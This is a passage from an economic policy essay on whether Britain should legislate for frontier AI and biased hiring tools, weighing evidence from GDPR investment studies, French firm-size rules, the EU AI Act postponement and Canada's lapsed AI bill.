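The interview came a day after Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. Reynolds accepted that such models were a security problem but argued that Britain might need the same technology to defend itself, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Losing access could also reduce economic growth. Filippucci and colleagues list access to the world's most advanced models as one condition for the growth they project, so the estimate behind the committee's £400 billion figure gives Reynolds's argument some support.

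Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reports. Byrne is right. Britain sets conditions for foreign cars and medicines, and can do the same for foreign software. Reynolds is also right that a British law could not slow development in America or China. They disagree about what a developer would do if it disliked the British terms.

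Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer makes £10 billion a year in profit worldwide, including £400 million in Britain, and that compulsory British tests would cost it £40 million a year. If it considered only Britain, it would do better to stay, accept the tests and keep the remaining £360 million. But it may fear that other countries will copy the British law. If they all did, at the same share of profit, the tests would cost it £1 billion a year. Leaving Britain would make sense if doing so reliably stopped the law from spreading, because the developer would lose £400 million a year instead of £1 billion.

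The company should leave only if staying would raise the chance of worldwide copying by more than 37.5 percentage points. That seems like a large effect for one medium-sized market to have, so a threat to leave over modest tests would not be very convincing. The threat would be more convincing if the tests delayed each release by months, or if Parliament could ban a model outright.

A joint rule would make leaving much harder. If countries that provided half of the company's profit jointly required the tests, it would have to give up £5 billion a year to avoid a cost of at most £1 billion. This is the best argument for Burnham's plan to seek an agreement through the G20. Burnham also told MPs that people at the leading AI companies had said to him that intervention was needed, which suggests developers might accept one. Byrne was less confident, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently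 redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

Foreign governments, as well as developers, can cut off Britain's access to AI models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so the block could not have been a response to one.

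A month later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that other countries could cut off British scientists from key technologies "at a whim". According to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026), the MPs wanted a realistic plan for Britain to develop its own capabilities in critical areas. Such a plan would take years and a great deal of money, but it would address Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Leaving developers alone does not address that dependence, because a foreign government can still overrule them.

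The danger is more immediate for AISI. Constantin reports that officials fear AISI could lose early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. A company might stop helping British testers but keep selling to British customers, since it would lose no sales. A law that gave AISI a right to early access would prevent this only if the company were willing to accept the law to stay in the British market.

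Britain could lose early access to AI models even without passing a law. Computer Weekly reported that MPs had doubted whether developers were giving the institute the access they agreed to at the 2023 summit. In September 2026, RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain. This account needs confirmation, because RIA Novosti is a Russian state news agency and officials evidently still had some early access in December. If the account is accurate, holding off on a law did not protect the cooperation it was meant to preserve.

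If American developers did leave, British companies might keep using advanced AI from elsewhere. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models that anyone can download, and that these are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. A badly designed British law might therefore push companies from models that AISI has tested to models whose developers have no relationship with AISI.

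Reynolds's argument is much weaker against rules on bias. Parliament can require a British retailer to examine its hiring records, tell applicants about the software and let them challenge a decision. Those duties would give an American developer little reason to withdraw its model. Requiring the developer to help the retailer test for bias is riskier, because the developer might respond by forbidding customers to use its model for hiring, but Britain would then lose only that use of the model. Ministers who want an international agreement before they regulate frontier models could therefore regulate biased hiring tools without waiting for the G20.

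## What the evidence shows about regulation, delay and investment

British ministers fear that an AI law would drive developers away, while some of their critics fear that a law promised but not yet passed deters investors. Both fears depend on how strongly companies respond to rules, which economists have measured mostly for laws that have little to do with AI. The closest match is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Like the EU's AI Act, it covers many industries, binds foreign companies that serve Europeans and carries large fines. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018.

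### Venture investment after the GDPR

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment, money put into young companies in the hope of fast growth, in Europe with that in the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. After enforcement of the regulation began, European companies made 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was about 31 percent for companies that relied heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals.

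The estimated fall of a quarter is relative to the number of deals Europe would have had without the law. The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in America to estimate that number. Suppose each place starts with 100 deals a month, and Europe then falls to 90 while America rises to 120. European deals are 25 percent lower than if they had kept pace with America's, although they have fallen only 10 percent. The method also exaggerates the loss if investors move their money from Europe to America. If ten deals moved, Europe would have 90 and America 110, and the estimated fall would be 18 percent instead of 10.

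Foreign investors withdrew the most. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) grouped investors in European companies by where they were based and again measured the changes relative to the United States.

| Investor's home | Fall in number of deals | Fall in amount per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22.2% | 41.9% |
| Another EU country | 15.8% | 35.8% |
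| Same country as the company | 12.1% | 28.1% |

Obeying the GDPR costs a company the same whoever invests in it, so cost alone can't explain the differences in this table. Local investors may have known more about how strictly their national authority would enforce the law. They may also have had fewer good alternatives than American investors, who could invest at home.

Later work by some of the same economists narrows the result. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises an analysis of 97,717 deals, which found that European deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to American deals. This cost Europe about $1.6 billion a year. The fall among EU investors was no longer statistically significant, and the American withdrawal shrank over time. The latest version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*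 (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that don't. This is a better design, because a general slump in Europe would affect both. It found a relative fall of 19.2 percent in deals with American investors and no European partner. The safest conclusion is that American investors became less willing to fund European data companies on their own, at least for a time.

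Most of the damage to investment came after enforcement began in 2018. The effects were much smaller in the two years after the law's adoption in 2016, when companies could read it but did not yet have to obey it. Deals for companies that sell to consumers fell significantly in that period, while deals for companies that sell to other businesses fell only once enforcement began.

However, the GDPR studies can't show what happens while companies wait for a government to write a law. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, two years before the data begin. Throughout the "before" period, companies knew that a law was coming but not what it would contain, much as British AI companies do now. If that uncertainty had already reduced investment, the studies' baseline would include the reduction.

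Jia and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other countries, but they conclude more generally that a country that relies on foreign investors may lose more from strict rules. Each country therefore has a reason to keep its own rules lax, even if all of them would be better off with strict ones. This supports Burnham's preference for an international agreement, if AI investors behave like the investors in these studies.

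### The disappearing apps

The GDPR's estimated effects are larger for mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until the autumn of 2017, but 600,000 left in the quarter when enforcement began. Over a third of all apps disappeared around that time, and the arrival of new ones fell by 47.2 percent. The researchers modeled how much people valued different apps and estimated that users would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps. This estimate excludes the value of better privacy.

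The main difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. In the year after GDPR enforcement began, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7 and 50 percent of apps by developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but the same pattern would appear if Google had removed apps everywhere for its own reasons.

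A response published by the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed outdated apps from its store for the first time in the store's ten years, after announcing in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop.

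The Oxford criticism badly weakens the claim about apps that left, but it weakens the claim about new apps less. Janßen and colleagues also had figures for Apple's store, where the number of new apps fell by about half too. Google's clean-up can't explain that drop. But the fall started before May 2018 on both stores, so developers may have been anticipating the law or losing interest in a crowded market.

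Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. Asked about difficulties in complying, 85 percent mentioned paperwork and 36 percent mentioned not knowing the law's details. Known burdens troubled more developers than uncertainty did, although the law's text had been public for over three years by then. The survey also missed developers who had given up altogether.

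### French firms with 49 employees

The best measure of the burden of a rule that everybody understands comes from French labour law. Once a company has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used patents to examine whether companies innovate less to avoid growing past that size.

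Aghion and colleagues found a sharp dip in the share of innovating companies just below the 50-employee threshold. Larger companies might innovate more for many other reasons, so the researchers also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a company's products rose unexpectedly. Most companies innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers estimated that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7 percent, which would lower yearly growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

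The loss was confined to minor patents. A company that will cross the threshold anyway has a reason to try for a big success, since a small one would bring the new duties without much extra profit. Some research on the GDPR suggests the opposite, that companies gave up radical new products for small improvements. So these studies don't show whether an AI law would discourage breakthroughs or minor improvements.

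AI laws have thresholds too, and a developer might train a slightly smaller model to stay below 10²⁵ operations. But a French company can survive for decades with 49 employees, whereas a frontier developer that stopped at a fixed amount of computation would probably fall behind its rivals. The French result is more relevant to an AI law that exempts small companies and then imposes many duties at once when they grow.

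### Not knowing what the rule will be

*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) builds an index of uncertainty about government policy from how often newspapers wrote about it. People read 12,000 articles to check the method. The American index rose sharply around close elections, the September 11 attacks and the 2011 dispute over the government's debt limit. When the index was high, companies in industries that depend heavily on government policy, such as defence and health care, invested less and employed fewer people.

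The Cato Institute's research summary, *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, reports that an increase in uncertainty like the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 was followed by a fall of about 6 percent in American investment. It cautions that the result is "not necessarily causal". A financial crisis occurred between those dates, and a recession can both reduce investment and leave politicians arguing about what to do. The uncertainty index also covers taxes, wars and public spending, so a delayed British AI bill would barely move it. The 6 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how much that delay reduces investment.

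Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, reviewed research and concluded that rules have mixed effects, while uncertainty about rules consistently discourages investment, especially by smaller companies. For example, they report that the first company to introduce a new type of medical device spends about a third longer in the American approval process than later ones do, and that clear official guidance shortens the wait.

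Their advice to make rules clear and stable is sensible, but their claim that uncertainty does more harm than regulation itself is hard to establish. The device example involves applying an existing law rather than waiting for a new one. The GDPR brought new costs and uncertainty at the same time, and Jia and colleagues list uncertainty about compliance as only one possible reason for the fall in deals, alongside the higher cost of collecting and using data. To tell which does more harm, researchers would need to measure both effects in the same industry, for example by comparing companies that received clear guidance with similar companies that did not.

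A settled rule may even attract investment. Soares (2026) examined the EU's law on crypto-assets, which replaced separate national rules. Venture funding for European cryptocurrency companies subject to the law rose 7 to 9 percent relative to similar companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. The gain was in late-stage funding, with no significant change for new companies. But American regulators were suing several large cryptocurrency exchanges during part of the period, which may explain part of the relative gain by making California less attractive to investors.

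### Studies of AI rules

*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) uses six years of data on approvals, patent applications and venture funding to compare healthcare devices that use AI before and after the EU announced its AI Act. It found no lasting, statistically significant change, although averages in one dataset, from the OECD, differed between EU and non-EU countries.

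This is mildly reassuring, but it was an easy test for the Act. Its high-risk duties were not yet in force, so the study could detect only the effect of expecting them. Makers of medical devices were already used to strict approval rules, so one more set may have made little difference to them. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants had faced far less regulation, so its investors might have reacted more strongly.

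Survey evidence is less favourable. A third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, according to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, while 60 percent had not. Developers mostly blamed data-handling rules and safety checks, so the AI Act was probably not the only cause. The survey also doesn't distinguish useful features from ones the law was right to stop. If a hiring company removed a tool that guessed applicants' emotions from their faces, the survey would count the removal as a loss even though the regulation had worked as intended.

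### The EU's postponement

The EU's rules for high-risk AI, which include its main requirements on bias, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them in its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The Commission wanted to reduce compliance costs and give businesses more time, according to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*.

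The member states gave the changes their final approval on 29 June 2026. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028 (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence: Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, 2026). The changes were in force by 29 July, days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

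The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* that companies had worried about that deadline because they lacked the standards and technical guidelines they needed to comply. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, describes the delay as a way to give EU policymakers time to produce the standards and guidelines. So the EU postponed its rules partly because its own preparations were late.

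The Council said the change would provide "greater legal certainty", and fixed dates do help, but the process also created uncertainty. For more than seven months, companies had to decide whether to spend money preparing for a deadline that might be postponed, and they got a final answer only five weeks before it. Those that had prepared on time had paid for work that slower competitors could put off. The new date for hiring tools is more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

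Investors' reaction is hard to see so far. Private AI investment in Europe rose by 7.2 percent in 2025, but the Commission proposed the delay only six weeks before the year ended. A useful test would compare funding for European companies that make high-risk AI products with funding for those that make other AI products, before and after November 2025. If the delay helped, funding for the first group should have risen more.

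The postponement may also do harm that investment figures don't measure. In *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), the Spanish research foundation Funcas accepts that a delay would make compliance easier but expects it to weaken the EU's power to set global standards. Funcas thinks the AI Act could reduce Europe's dependence on American technology if the EU also reformed its capital markets. That reform is important because rules alone do not give a European company the money to build a frontier model.

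### The UK without a bill

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI data, puts private AI investment in the UK at $5.9 billion in 2025, the third-highest figure in the world but a small fraction of the American figure. The table adds figures for 2023 and 2024 from earlier editions of the index. Stanford sometimes revises its figures slightly between editions. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

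| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total, 2013–25 | Newly funded companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 67.2 | 109.1 | 285.9 | 757.3 | 1,953 |
| China | 7.8 | 9.3 | 12.4 | 131.8 | 161 |
| UK | 3.8 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 34.1 | 172 |
| France | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 15.6 | 84 |
| Canada | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 19.6 | 79 |
| Germany | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 17.2 | 92 |

British investment grew by about 20 percent in 2024, the year Labour promised a law on frontier models, and by about 30 percent in 2025, when ministers postponed it. The unfulfilled promise evidently did not stop this growth, but nobody knows whether investment would have grown faster with a law or with a clear decision not to have one.

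How well the UK has done at attracting investment depends on the comparison. Its share of world investment fell from about 3 percent in 2024 to 1.7 percent in 2025, but its share of investment outside the United States fell only from about 11 percent to 10 percent. Investment grew much faster in France and Germany, where the EU's AI Act applies, than in the UK in 2025, yet the total for Europe outside the UK was about $15 billion in both 2024 and 2025. Both supporters and opponents of the Act could cite these figures.

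A few huge deals also distort the totals. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in 2025, more than all British AI companies had received since 2013. Very large deals made up about 73 percent of the value of global AI investment, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). The same paper puts IT infrastructure's share of European AI venture capital in 2025 at 65 percent, but at only 28 percent for EU member states alone, a difference due mostly to one group of investors in one country.

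This makes a modest effect of delay almost impossible to see in national figures. If uncertainty had reduced British investment by 5 percent in 2025, the loss would have been about $300 million. The average AI deal worldwide was worth $66.5 million, so four or five deals of that size, or one fairly large one, could have hidden the loss. Detecting it would take data on individual deals, as in the GDPR studies, and a comparison group of British companies that the promised law would not have affected.

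Research figures are also hard to interpret. The UK, Canada and France each produced one notable AI model in 2025, compared with 50 in the United States, 31 in China and five in South Korea, according to Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*. South Korea had already passed its AI law, while the UK and Canada had none. Such counts also depend on whether the compilers classify a company like Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American owner, as British or American.

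### Canada after its bill lapsed

Canada tried and failed to pass a joint policy. In June 2022, its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. In November 2023, the government proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose AI. The bill then stalled in committee, where members were stuck on the privacy part. It was still there in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament suspended, which ended the bill.

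In Canada, as in Britain with copyright, a dispute over another subject delayed the rules on AI. The Canadian government had also left much of the detail to later regulations, so companies could not have known their duties even if the bill had passed quickly.

Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI under the next government in May 2025, soon announced that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on adoption and economic growth. By the end of that year, the government had not introduced a replacement for the AI part of the bill. It kept the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which had opened in November 2024 without regulatory powers, and continued a C$2 billion programme to expand the country's computing power.

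Some provinces acted on bias and on people's right to know about automated decisions. Since September 2023, Quebec has required organisations to tell people when software alone makes a decision about them. Ontario has, since January 2026, required employers with at least 25 staff to say in job advertisements if they use AI to screen applicants. These laws don't deal with loss of control or biological attacks. Canada therefore has some binding rules on ordinary uses and mostly voluntary arrangements for frontier models.

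Private AI investment in Canada rose by about 80 percent in 2024, when the federal bill was pending, and by about 48 percent in 2025, after it lapsed. If the bill had been holding back investment, growth should have accelerated after the lapse. French investment grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, while the EU's law was coming into force. These figures are evidence against a large effect of the Canadian bill, but they can't rule out a small one. Cohere alone raised $500 million in August 2025, more than a tenth of Canada's total for the year, and its investors may have cared more about the company's prospects than about the bill's lapse.

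### What else drives the figures

Capital was scarcer in Europe long before anyone proposed an AI law. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2 percent of the economy in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States, according to NBER. American venture funds have raised about $800 billion more than European ones since 2013. By comparison, the estimated loss of American investment because of the GDPR would total $16 billion over ten years.

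Market size also matters. Private AI investment in 2025 was about $840 per person in the United States, $100 in Canada, $85 in the UK and $65 in France. Canada is ahead of the UK on this measure, but the United States still leads by a wide margin because the largest developers are there and investors prefer to back companies that are already ahead.

Europe has only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen note that people often blame regulation for this, but that small capital markets and different laws in each country also make it hard for European companies to grow. Data centres also need cheap and plentiful electricity. In December 2025, Google's parent company agreed to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect so that it could build data centres and power supplies faster. An AI bill would not change the electricity prices that British industry pays,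 which are among the highest in the rich world.

Government money also complicates the comparison. China's private investment looks small partly because the index leaves out state-backed funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The UK government buys an unusually large amount of AI by European standards, awarding $1.6 billion in contracts between 2013 and 2024, compared with $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*.

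Talent does not simply follow capital or light regulation. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with a drop of 80 percent in the last year. American AI investment more than doubled in 2025, while the federal government was trying to remove rules on AI. Something else, such as immigration policy or better jobs in other countries, must have discouraged people from moving.

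A country can also lead in investment without leading in use. Only 28.3 percent of people in the United States use generative AI, which puts the country 24th in the world, compared with 61 percent in Singapore. Ministers who want British businesses to benefit from AI could therefore learn more from Singapore's adoption than from America's investment.

### Rules on bias and rules on frontier models

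Most of this evidence is about laws that apply to many ordinary companies, as rules on biased hiring tools would. The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which these tools depend on, and its effects were largest for young companies that handle a lot of data. A badly designed law on hiring software could affect small suppliers in the same way. The British frontier law that Labour promised would have applied to only a few of the world's richest developers, so it would be a mistake to use the 26 percent fall in venture deals to predict its cost.

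A frontier law might still have some effect on small companies. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, an American group that lobbies for start-ups, discusses state laws on frontier models separately from laws on high-risk uses. It argues that rules for the largest models also affect the start-ups that build products on them. A developer might pass on its costs or release a model later. This is plausible, but Engine offers an opinion without measuring the effect.

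OpenAI had opposed earlier state bills regulating frontier AI, but according to Engine it supported the Illinois law, which requires outside audits from 2028. It may have hoped that a few similar state laws would become a national standard and spare it from fifty different ones. Whatever its motive, its support suggests that it did not expect the audits to ruin its business.

Researchers will soon have a better test in Europe, because the EU's duties on frontier models are already in force and its rules on hiring tools are not. They could check whether frontier developers released models later in Europe than elsewhere once those duties began, and whether funding for European hiring software falls as the deadline for the hiring rules approaches. If regulation hurt only the hiring software companies, that would be a reason to simplify rules on bias, not to delay a law on frontier models.
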